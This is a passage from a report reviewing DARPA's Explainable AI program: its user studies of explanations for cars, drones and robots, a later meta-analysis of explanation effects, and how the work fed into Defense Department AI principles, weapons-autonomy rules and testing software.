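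For the test of trust, the researchers moved the software to CARLA, a driving simulator. There the car failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. It failed less often when it received the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Like the advice in the 2019 system, these remarks described the current situation, and the software converted them into commands.

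Kim and colleagues recruited the 20 participants online, according to the paper's supplemental material. Ten saw only the car's behavior. The other ten also saw attention maps, written reasons, and how the car drove before and after it received advice. All rated their trust from 1 to 5. Explanations raised trust slightly, and advice raised it much more. Kim and colleagues call the increase from advice significant but report no statistical test.

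This experiment is the main evidence for Turek's 2021 statement that advice improves trust significantly beyond explanations alone, but it is weak evidence. People who saw the car take advice also saw it stop where it had previously failed to, and they might have trusted it more after any improvement. Showing a comparison group the same improvement with a different cause, such as a software update, could have tested this.

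It is also unclear whether more trust was appropriate. A passenger who learns that the car needs someone to tell it about a red light has good reason to watch it more closely. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had failed. The answers might have shown whether participants understood that the car needed this help, but the researchers published only the ratings of trust and improvement.

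### Choosing between two drones

Users of PARC's system, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for each mission. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes the missions, in which simulated drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. The risks depend on the terrain, the drone's flight decisions and the goals of the mission.

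COGLE offered three kinds of explanation. A "what" explanation compared what the two drones do on a mission. A "why" explanation related the difference to each drone's strengths and weaknesses. A "where" explanation marked the risks on a map to help the user interpret the flight plans.

The team determined each drone's competence through counterfactual experiments, similar to those Charles River's team ran on its game agents. Suppose one drone loses its package in 6 of 20 missions over a steep pass. The researchers lower the pass, leave everything else the same and fly the missions again. If the drone now loses only one package, steep terrain is probably a weakness. If a second drone loses two packages at either height, the software can recommend that drone for missions over steep ground and give the reason.

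In one part of the project, researchers studied whether the explanations taught people to predict which drone would do better. Participants made a choice and then received an explanation. The explanations had only a small effect on how well participants learned to choose on their own.

Stefik and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the many ways a mission's features can combine. If terrain, route, altitude and goal could each take five values, there would be 5⁴ = 625 kinds of mission, and a user who studied 30 of them would have seen less than 5%. The user might learn little about the next mission from an accurate explanation of the last one.

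They later concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision, when the user and the AI are working on the same mission. The user then wouldn't have to infer a general rule from past cases. This is a plausible explanation for the disappointing result, but the study did not test it. SRI's guessing game offers some support, since players saw explanations before they guessed and won slightly more often. But an explanation given in advance could also persuade a user to accept a bad recommendation, so a test of COGLE's proposal would have to measure this effect.

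The conclusion is also relevant to the after-mission review in DARPA's drone scenario. The review comes before the operator's next decision but explains the previous mission, so it helps only if that mission and the decision have enough in common.

Later research on robots also favors explaining early, though before a robot's failure rather than before a user's choice. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) compared robots that explained failures after they happened with robots that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People had more trust in the robots that explained beforehand and rated their explanations as more timely and easier to understand.

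### A robot that opens medicine bottles

The UCLA team asked which explanations make people trust a robot. Its robot opened medicine bottles, including some with safety caps. A video of this task can show a hand on a cap but not how hard the hand is pushing, which is essential information. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues therefore recorded 64 demonstrations with a glove that contained 26 force sensors (*A tale of two explanations*, 2019).

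The robot chose its actions with two models. The symbolic planner was a stochastic grammar that had learned from the demonstrations which sequences of actions open a bottle. The touch model matched the forces on the robot's gripper to an equivalent state of a human hand and predicted what a person would do next. Another program combined the two models' probabilities for each action. Suppose the robot has grasped a cap. The planner gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and pinching 0.4, while the touch model gives them 0.2 and 0.7. In a simplified version of the method, the program multiplies the probabilities and gets 0.12 for pushing and 0.28 for pinching, so the robot pinches the cap.

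The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, and two of the bottles were new to it. The combined system succeeded significantly more often than either the touch model or the planner alone. Those two did not differ significantly overall, but the touch model did better on the cap that the robot had to pinch at particular points, and the planner adapted better to the new bottles.

In the user study, 150 people in five equal groups watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once. One group saw only the video. Three groups also saw live displays of the planner's sequence of actions, the forces on the gripper, or both. After each attempt, the last group received a short text summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

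Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanations and repeatedly predicted the next action from a list of eight. The averages come from Edmonds and colleagues' supplementary materials.

| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
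| Forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planner's actions | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Actions and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The planner's display significantly improved both trust and prediction, with or without the forces. The forces alone did not significantly improve either. The text summary improved prediction (p = 0.036) but not trust. This result could be due to chance, because five groups allow ten comparisons, but the two measures can plausibly differ, since someone who understands a robot well may correctly predict that it will do the wrong thing. Edmonds and colleagues still treated accurate prediction as a second measure of trust.

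The text was also less detailed than the displays and came at the end, while the displays changed with every action. The study therefore does not show that people trust diagrams more than words.

It also does not show that the extra trust was appropriate. All the groups had seen one success and one failure, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with the robot's actual success rate. They suggest that the planner's display made the robot's decisions seem rational. That impression could raise trust just as easily when a robot performs poorly.

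Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the parts of a system that earn the most trust may not be the ones that contribute most to its performance. The evidence for this is limited to the touch model, which was important for the most difficult cap but whose display did little for trust. The combined system performed best, and its display also had the highest trust rating. In a *Smithsonian* article, Edmonds and Zhu say that designers should aim for both performance and explanation from the start. They also point out that trusting a robot to do one task is different from trusting it in general.

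The robot's software became part of the program's toolkit, as XAITK's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* describes.

### Robots that learn the user's priorities

Song-Chun Zhu and his UCLA colleagues later studied explanations that help a robot learn from its user. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) objected that most explainable systems explain a fixed model. The user learns about the machine, but her responses rarely change its decisions.

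In their computer game, a user commands three robot scouts that must cross an unknown area of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can save time, investigate suspected bombs, explore, or collect gold. The researchers gave each user, but not the scouts, a set of percentages that fixed how much each goal mattered. These percentages are the "values" in the paper's title.

In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the user accepts or rejects it. The scouts then revise their estimate of her priorities. They assume she tends to accept routes that suit her priorities, so if she rejects a detour to collect gold, they lower their estimate of how much she cares about gold. They also assume she is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, so the scouts consider why she chose this combination over the other seven. If they have been overestimating the importance of gold and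 she rejects only the detour, they treat the rejection as a deliberate correction.

Yuan and colleagues divided 135 people into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw a full explanation that included the drawbacks, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing. The scouts learned by the same method in all three groups, so any difference in what they learned came from the users' answers.

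The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well the scouts ranked the goals. It is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Four goals make six pairs, so if the scouts order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The scouts scored 0.2 with users who saw only proposals, 0.4 with those who saw brief reasons and 0.5 with those who saw full explanations. Both kinds of explanation raised τ significantly, but full explanations were not significantly better than brief ones.

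By the end of the game, however, users who saw full explanations were best at estimating what the scouts believed, followed by those who saw brief reasons. Users who saw only proposals did not improve during the game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the better understanding did not help the scouts more because users may have been too busy with the rest of the game to apply it, or because eight possible answers may have been too few to express it.

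Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination in the end, so users may have had little reason to distrust them. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) fits this explanation because it concludes that a robot gains more trust by adapting to its user's values when the risk is high.

The study shows that explanations can improve the information a machine gets from its user. BBN's experiments had provided little evidence of this. However, the researchers did not test whether better estimates led to better missions. The users also had simple priorities that were shown on the screen, whereas real users may not know exactly how much time they would give up for safety.

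### Who decides, and when

The projects gave their users different roles, which makes it hard to compare the effects of their explanations.

| System | Who decides | When the explanation comes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's car | The car, sometimes with the user's advice | During the drive | Noticing what the car has missed |
| COGLE's drones | The user, who picks a drone | After the choice, in the user study | Choosing better on later missions |
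| UCLA's bottle robot | The robot | During the task, or just after it for the text | Judging and predicting the robot |
| UCLA's scouts | The scouts propose routes and the user accepts or rejects them | Before each answer | Correcting the scouts' priorities |

Only the scouts' users received an explanation before making a decision that changed how the machines behaved. The benefit of these explanations is consistent with the COGLE team's view about timing, although explaining before a decision is easy in a game that waits for the user's answer.

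Berkeley's controller plans three seconds ahead, and a passenger who reads that it has missed a stop sign may have less than three seconds to respond. If she has already seen the sign, she can brake more quickly than she can give advice. She could avoid this problem by setting rules before the trip, but the participants in Berkeley's trust study did not write any.

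## What the program concluded in 2021 and how its participants judged it

In July 2021, Turek presented six conclusions about the whole program. Berkeley's trust study is the main evidence for one of them. By then the teams had tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. About 10,800 of them, or 85%, took part on their own, for example on Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

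Each team tested its own system on its own task, so these numbers come from separate experiments, not a single large one. Turek did not report how many studies found a benefit or how large the benefits were. The only report he cites alongside his conclusions covers just the first phase, so the evidence for those conclusions has to come from the teams' own studies.

### Six conclusions about users

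| What Turek concluded | Closest evidence from the teams |
|---|---|
| Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions. | SRI's players were willing to spend points to see explanations. |
| Explanations improve performance only if the task is difficult enough. | In Oregon State's 4-Towers game, most people predicted some of the agent's decisions without help. |
| Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable for edge cases. | At SRI and Rutgers, explanations helped people anticipate the system's errors. |
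| The effort of interpreting explanations can hurt performance. | People who received every explanation ran out of time at Oregon State and felt overwhelmed at SRI. |
| Measures can change over time. | First impressions of the Dallas team's cooking software affected how many mistakes students made later. |
| A system that takes advice gains significantly more trust than one that only explains. | Twenty people rated Berkeley's simulated car. |

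The claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong has the best support. SRI and Rutgers found this separately, with different kinds of explanation, and both studies used comparison groups. But Rutgers's participants also doubted correct answers more, so explanations could make users of a mostly accurate system do worse overall. Neither study offers much direct evidence about edge cases.

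Two teams also found signs that too much explanation hurts performance. This could be because explanations take mental effort to process, or because people who see more of them have more chances to be misled by one. Neither study separated the two effects.

The claim about difficulty is partly arithmetic. If people already get 95 of 100 cases right, explanations can correct at most five. Charles River's experience suggests that a task can also be too difficult. An earlier scenario proved too complicated to explain in an hour, and the team then made its main task just hard enough for an AI helper to be useful. Neither Charles River nor Oregon State compared easy and hard versions of the same task.

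Players in one SRI study gave up points to get explanations, which is better evidence that they wanted them than answers to a questionnaire would be. But SRI's other study showed that how much people like explanations is a poor guide to how useful the explanations are.

"Measures can change over time" is too vague to test. Turek probably meant that a user's trust or understanding may be different after an hour than after ten minutes. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it does little to show which explanations work.

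The conclusion about advice has the weakest support, given the flaws in Berkeley's small study.

In his conclusions about difficulty, errors and effort, Turek described conditions under which explanations might improve people's decisions. He did not conclude that they generally do, although DARPA had based the program on that expectation.

By 2021 DARPA had also broadened its idea of who needed explanations. Its 2016 call was about end users. Turek added developers, who need finer detail to debug and refine a system, and policymakers and regulators, who need to know whether its decisions are defensible and meet legal requirements. His timeline shows people using explanations from the first prototype through acceptance testing to reviews after a mission.

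### The Explainable AI Toolkit

DARPA had planned a software library with modules for machine learning and human-computer interaction. This library became the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK, which Hu, Tunison and colleagues introduced in *XAITK* (2021), published in *Applied AI Letters*. The same issue carried the managers' retrospective and a paper by Clancey and Hoffman.

Kitware, a software company on the Berkeley team, led the work on the toolkit, XAITK, which combines a searchable repository of the teams' separate contributions with a common software framework. The contributions cover both of DARPA's problem areas, and each has its own license.

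The part with the clearest record of maintenance is xaitk-saliency, a free Python package that makes saliency maps for image classifiers, object detectors, programs that match similar images, and reinforcement learning agents. Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022) describes a test of two detectors on aerial images. Both found the same pedestrians with similar confidence, but the maps showed that one concentrated on heads and feet and the other on torsos. An engineer could then check how well each detector works when something hides people's legs. Kitware also cautions that such maps do not completely explain a model.

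Developers were still maintaining the xaitk-saliency package in 2026. Its *Release Notes* list at least 20 releases, and Anaconda's *xaitk-saliency* page offers version 0.14.2. Anaconda's *xaitk-jatic* page shows a January 2026 update to a companion package for defense testing. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has paid for the later work.

DARPA therefore got software that outlasted the program, which many research projects do not achieve. But this package covers only one kind of explanation, and it mainly helps people who build or test models. It does not include the dialogues, causal narratives and review procedures that the teams had designed for end users. The release record also does not show whether the teams' separate contributions were maintained.

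### Charles River's four lessons

Turek's conclusions are all about users. The Charles River team's retrospective, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, draws four lessons, some of which concern the AI itself:

- Explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation.
- Many agents that seem to perform well are too brittle to explain.
- Causal models allow rich explanations, but it is hard to decide how to present them.
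- Users form badly wrong mental models of AI, and these are hard to change.

The lesson about brittleness matters most for the program, because DARPA had assumed that better tools could extract a trained system's reasons. The Amidar agent had memorized its moves, so there were no general reasons behind them for a tool to extract. The evidence is good for the agents the team tested, but the claim about "many" agents is based on three training methods and seven environments, two of them versions of Pong.

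The team had added explanations to agents that were already trained. It suggested that future work make agents explainable during training, for example by penalizing them for behavior that is hard to explain or by giving them features that people understand instead of pixels. This is close to Rudin's view that designers should build understandable models from the start. Training agents this way could reduce their performance, as Berkeley found when it concentrated its driving controller's attention on fewer regions.

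Because explanations have to be tailored, it is harder to draw conclusions about the whole program. Charles River's researchers wrote that a good explanation depends on the user's technical training, the time available and how well the user has to understand the AI. If they are right, an explanation that helps a StarCraft player in an hour-long session may not help a drone operator who has two minutes.

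Their lesson about mental models comes mostly from watching players in one game. In pilot tests, the researchers found it critical to tell people beforehand what the AI could do, but some people still formed wrong ideas after being told. The Dallas team's results also suggest that first impressions last, which makes the lesson more credible.

The Charles River team also concluded that a simpler, more consistent AI might produce better results with a human partner than a more capable but unpredictable one, which conflicts with DARPA's wish to keep performance high. Suppose a person working alone succeeds in 60% of cases. One AI succeeds in 80%, but she can't tell when it will fail, so she leaves every case to it and the pair succeeds in 80%. Another AI succeeds in only 70%, but she knows when it will fail. If she takes over those cases and succeeds in 60% of them, the pair succeeds in 70%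 + 0.6 × 30% = 88%.

The example holds only if she knows every failure in advance and can step in. Charles River's players came close to this because the researchers had planted failures that followed fixed rules. The team did not compare a simple AI with a more capable one, so its conclusion is a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

### The psychology team's criticism

The psychology team doubted that much of the field's work was for users. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Miller and colleagues wrote that tools for interpreting machine learning mostly justify a system's design to other computer scientists. Ordinary people cannot make much sense of the tools' displays, which are full of code and statistics.

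They did not count or classify explanations to support this claim. The program's results partly fit it because some of the clearest practical gains, such as finding poisoned classifiers and mislabeled training images, went to people who build or inspect models. But Oregon State, PARC and UCLA had designed explanations for people without training in AI, and some of those explanations helped.

Hoffman and Miller's group also criticized the model of explanation behind DARPA's evaluations, although Hoffman's team had proposed much the same model in 2018. The group warned that some users might not engage with an explanation at all.

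They cited an experiment on nutrition decisions by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina. People who saw an explanation without the AI's recommendation made better decisions and learned more than people who saw the recommendation, with or without an explanation. The first group probably did better because they had to draw the conclusion themselves. For the truck video, the software might point out the boxes and the open tailgate but leave out the label "loading". This could keep an analyst from accepting a false alarm, but it would take longer, and it could make her decisions worse if the software is usually more accurate than she is.

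The group also cautioned that contrasting cases may help only users who already know what normal behavior looks like. Showing failures to other users may just frustrate them and make them distrust the system.

### How much rigor is enough

The psychology team also criticized how researchers test AI systems. In *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) objected to studies that recruit only Mechanical Turk workers and to artificial "toy" problems. They wanted experienced practitioners to do tasks that preserve the complexity of their real work. They also wanted specialists to study what users need before an agency announces a program, because developers tend to start designing without knowing this.

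One prospective user told the researchers that he would not use a system he could not understand within ten tries. Another wanted people to be able to complete 85% of the key tasks the first time they used a new tool. DARPA had set no such thresholds.

But Hoffman and Jalaeian's group also wanted smaller, simpler studies. They described a meeting where a senior official said the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because many had cost too much, taken too long and produced data that were already outdated. In their view, if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the system's design.

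Their example was a new workstation for operators of AWACS, a radar aircraft used in air defense. An analysis of the operators' work had found 40 problems with the old interface. Eighteen operators performed notably better on the new one after about five hours of use than on the old one after hundreds of hours. The workstation did not explain an AI's decisions, so the example shows only how much performance can improve when designers fix problems that users have.

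Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) developed this into a standard in *“Minimum Necessary Rigor” in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*. An evaluation has to provide convincing evidence that people can learn the system and that the technology is usable and useful. But tests of a prototype should not require a long series of large, complex experiments, which Klein and colleagues call "unnecessary rigor".

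There are strong reasons to test explanations on realistic tasks with experienced users, particularly since 85% of the program's participants took part without supervision. The case for very small studies is weaker, because later evidence suggests that explanations usually have only modest benefits. Ten people may be enough to reveal a confusing display, but not to measure a benefit of that size.

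### What explanations add to an AI's advice

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), Felix Haag of the University of Bamberg combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. Haag included only studies in which people chose between options with a right answer, received an explanation of any kind during the task, and were split into separate groups for each kind of help.

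Because the studies used different tasks, he expressed each effect as a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. For example, if individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
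|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With the same variation of 10 points, AI advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about 5 points over no help but by only 0.9 points over AI advice alone, so most of the benefit apparently comes from the advice.

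Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. In the 17 studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the average effect was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. In the four studies with a high risk, it was 0.28. Without those four, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), covering nine articles, had also found a small, statistically insignificant effect.

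No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that show how much each input mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The counterfactual result is disappointing, given how much the psychology team expected from contrasts, but its confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Haag concludes that the value of explanations depends heavily on the situation, much as Turek and the Charles River team had. His own data give this only limited support. When he removed five unusual results from the 68, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average effect was 0.10. This suggests that the benefit was small in all but a few of the situations researchers had tested.

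The average effect could be small because larger effects cancel out. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. If explanations help a user catch four more of its errors but also lead her to reject three more of its correct answers, she makes only one more correct decision. Rutgers found a similar pattern when people predicted a classifier's answers. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy changed the effect, because too few studies reported the necessary data or varied enough.

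His results apply better to DARPA's analyst than to its drone operator. He excluded studies in which people predicted what a model would do and studies that gave explanations only after the task, so much of the program's work on agents would not have qualified. He also did not measure learning, decision time or whether people trusted the AI at the right times.

An effect this small is also hard to detect in a very small study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 at the usual level of significance, a simple two-group study would need about 1,900 people in each group, compared with about 60 for an effect of 0.52. Klein and Hoffman could reply that a benefit too small for ten people to reveal isn't worth having. That is reasonable for a tool that one team of analysts uses, but an improvement of 0.9 percentage points over a million medical decisions would mean 9,000 more correct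 ones.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI don't test for a benefit. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test on people. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had run such a test, or 0.7% of the total. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

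The figure is almost certainly too low. The search used combinations of words such as "human experiment" or "user feedback", but none included "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as having no test. The total also includes papers that may not need a test, such as those that use explanations to find scientific principles that experts can check directly.

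Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. Smaller reviews that they cite found higher rates. Meike Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had tested explanations with users. Lindsay Wells and Tomasz Bednarz reviewed 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and found that eight had tested them with users. The true share is therefore probably well above 1%, but most researchers publish explanation methods without testing them on people.

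Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some tested only two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. DARPA required its teams to test explanations on people, which was a higher standard than most of the field followed, but the program's own studies often fell short of the realistic tasks and experienced users that Hoffman's team wanted.

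## Effects on defense AI policy, testing and later DARPA programs, 2018 to 2026

The Department of Defense's AI policies rely mostly on documentation, testing and training. They include no general requirement that AI explain its decisions to its users, which was DARPA's goal. The XAI program had a more direct effect on the software the department uses to test image recognition.

### The "traceable" principle

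In its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense promised to keep funding research on understanding and explaining AI decisions. That year it also asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises its leaders, to propose ethical principles for AI. The board worked on them for 15 months and consulted more than 100 experts, including Ed Felten, whose list of obstacles to understanding automated decisions appears in the psychology team's literature review. The board's *AI Principles* of October 2019 proposed that the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

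The Department of Defense adopted a revised version in February 2020, set out in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Under the "traceable" principle, the department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods". This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation".

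This principle is the closest to the XAI program. DARPA wanted future "warfighters" to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems, according to *XAI* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the department's office for operational testing.

| | XAI program | Board's proposal, 2019 | Adopted principle, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should understand | End users | Technical experts | "Relevant personnel" |
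| What they should understand | The system's decisions, strengths and weaknesses | The technology, its development and its operation | The technology, its development and its operation |
| What helps them | Explanations from the system | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation |

The department replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel", a term that can include the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind. But the principle does not define "relevant", and a system could comply with it without explaining anything to its user.

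Suppose a contractor delivers the truck classifier with a full record of its training clips, including when and where each was filmed. If the record showed that almost all the clips came from around noon, a reviewer could predict trouble with long shadows before anyone used the software. Such documentation can therefore help answer "When do you fail?", though it cannot answer "Why did you do that?" about a particular clip the software labeled "loading".

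The Defense Innovation Board explained its reasoning in a longer supporting document to its *AI Principles*. It chose the word "traceable" to match the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI principles, which the United States had approved in May 2019. For the development stage, it recommended datasheets, which record how people collected, cleaned and labeled a dataset and what it is suitable for. For systems in use, it suggested keeping logs of who used them and why, reviewing their performance after a deployment, and automatically testing them with hypothetical cases to look for bias or brittleness.

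These hypothetical cases resemble the Charles River team's experiments on game agents, and the reviews resemble Oregon State's procedure, but the board did not credit either team. Its main concern about the reviews was whether small devices at the front could store enough data.

The supporting document mentions the XAI program in two places. In a survey of the department's existing work, the board observed that explanations are morally important because they can give a user reasons that justify or excuse a decision. Under "reliable", it described explainability as a possible way to verify learning systems and cited the program as a sign of the department's commitment to such research. Neither passage concerns traceability, the principle that most resembles the program's goal. The program was part of the background to the principles, but there is little evidence that it shaped this one.

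The board also thought the need for explanations depended on the mission. It wrote that a system might need little or no assurance if no one's life, well-being or property was at risk. It considered understanding a system's logic critical to trust "at least in the near term", which leaves open whether people would still need explanations after long experience with a system.

Its discussion of responsibility comes closer to DARPA's reasoning. The board argued that a commander can be responsible for using an AI system only if the choice is voluntary, intentional and informed, and that such a choice requires suitable information about how the system behaves. An operator who doesn't know that a drone performs poorly among buildings cannot make an informed decision to send it into a city. Explanations can provide that knowledge, but training and test results may be enough.

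One of the board's examples involved secrecy rather than complexity, as COMPAS did. In 2016 a judge ruled that Idaho had violated due process by using an automated system to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not told recipients the formula, which turned out to rely on flawed data and contain statistical errors.

In its shorter document, the Defense Innovation Board discussed the "black box" problem of complex models and recommended research on reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers can repeat a result. Reproducibility would help researchers study these models but would not by itself explain them. For example, two laboratories could train the same network and get the same accuracy without knowing why it classifies a photograph as a cat.

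### Explainability in the rules for weapons

In June 2022, the department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for putting the five principles into practice. To build service members' trust in AI, the plan relied on training, testing, real-time monitoring, user feedback and measures of an algorithm's confidence. DARPA had considered outputs like confidence scores insufficient in 2016.

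The Department of Defense added explainability to its rules for weapons in January 2023, when it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive replaced one from 2012 and covers both weapons that can select and attack targets on their own and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of tampering.

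Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that this language was new. He connects it to the rise of deep learning after 2012 and to the department's AI principles. But the principles do not contain the word "explainable", so the department went further for weapons than it had for AI in general.

The directive calls for technology that is explainable *by* personnel, not *to* them. Read literally, this wording requires people to be able to explain the technology, but it does not require the weapon to explain its decisions. An engineer might meet this requirement by describing how a missile recognizes targets, what data it learned from and how it performed in tests, even if no one can say why the missile chose one truck over another.

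The directive separately requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display with the words "target selected" and a button to cancel the attack could meet these requirements without explaining why the system selected the target.

Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. There are exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks. Before fielding, the officials have to verify, among other things, that:

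- operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force;
- tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- the military can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior;
- operators and commanders have training that helps them understand the limits of its autonomy;
- the use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with the department's five principles.

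The officials' list does not include explanations of individual decisions. Traceability applies through the last item on the list, but the officials must answer more specific questions about testing and training. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Lauren Kahn (2023) concludes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the update mostly clarified existing policy rather than substantially changing it. The explainability clause fits her conclusion because it gave designers a new goal but no test for whether they had met it. The department assigned two offices to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles.

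The directive also does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to software that is not part of a weapon system, so it does not cover the systems in DARPA's two scenarios, an analyst's video search and a drone that delivers supplies. The five principles apply to such systems but do not mention explanations.

The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the department released in November 2023, reaches more of them. The voluntary toolkit guides project teams through questions about a system's purpose and risks, helps them record their answers and suggests tools for evaluating the system. Teams can choose explanation software where it seems useful, but the toolkit's main products are documentation and plans for testing and monitoring.

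### Saliency maps for testers

XAITK's saliency software reached the Defense Department through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program run by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. JATIC provides free Python packages for testing computer vision models. Some check the test data or alter images to imitate haze, blur or an attack, and Kitware's package makes saliency maps. The packages share formats, so a tester can prepare a model once and use it with several of them.

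Suppose a tester is evaluating software that finds trucks in aerial photographs. It finds 90% of them in pictures from around noon but only 60% in pictures from the late afternoon. The accuracy figures show that there is a problem, but not what causes it. The tester can use a version of RISE that Vitali Petsiuk, Kate Saenko and others adapted to object detectors. For a truck that the software found, it scores each random mask by how closely the new detection matches the original one, both in the box the software draws and in the probabilities it gives to each type of object. In a simplified version, the score is

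s = (overlap of the two boxes) × (similarity of the two sets of probabilities).

If a mask hides the truck's cab, the overlap might be 0.9 and the similarity 0.8, for a score of 0.72. If another mask hides only the truck's shadow, the values might fall to 0.3 and 0.5, for a score of 0.15. The map would highlight the shadow because the detection depends on it more than on the cab.

The tester now hypothesizes that the software recognizes trucks partly by the short shadows they cast at noon. She can't confirm this from the heat map alone, so she edits the shadows out of 50 noon photographs. If the software found 45 of the trucks in the originals but finds only 20 in the edited versions, the developers know that they need training pictures with more varied shadows.

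This is a practical use of the program's work, although the user is a tester rather than an analyst or drone operator. By contrast, the DOT&E page does not show that testers had adopted the program's methods. In May 2022, after the program had ended, it still described what XAI "aims to create".

Testing the model alone also leaves out the person who will use it. In *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), Stephen Hood argued that agencies should measure how well people and AI perform together. Hood worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, and did the research at the National Intelligence University. He varied how much detail an AI gave about its recommendations.

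Experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations were more explainable, but those who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. When Hood let professionals choose the level of explanation, they were more accurate regardless of the level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. They also said they relied more on advice that came with more explanation, but their decisions showed that they had not.

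The difference between what people reported and what they did supports DARPA's decision to measure performance and trust separately. Hood's finding about choice also suggests an easy way to improve an interface, since offering a choice would not require a new way to explain the model. This change would be worth testing on analysts' real work, because people might benefit from a choice in a short experiment but stop using it when they are busy. The monograph presents Hood's own views and does not set policy for the intelligence agencies.

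### Machines that report their own competence

In 2019, while the XAI teams were still at work, DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a program to build learning systems that assess their own abilities and report them to their human partners in understandable terms. It addressed two of Gunning's questions, "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?", but relied more on the machine to answer them.

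A drone might report that it completes 95% of deliveries over open country and 70% among buildings, and that today's wind is stronger than any it has trained in. An operator could use this report to choose a mission without knowing how the drone plans its route, and without generalizing from past missions as COGLE's users had to.

A system's estimates of its own competence are easier to check than its explanations. If a drone predicts a 90% chance of success for each of 100 missions and completes only 70, its estimates are too optimistic. A similar count can't establish whether the drone avoided a ridge for the reason stated in its explanation. But the estimates are hardest to make in unfamiliar conditions, where the operator most needs them, because the drone has little experience to base them on.

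The Defense Innovation Board had identified the same need under its "governable" principle. It wrote that AI systems in high-risk uses need to recognize when they don't know something or are operating outside the conditions they were designed for, and then stop or ask a person for guidance. DARPA started the competence program before XAI's final results, so the program is better described as a related effort than as XAI's successor.

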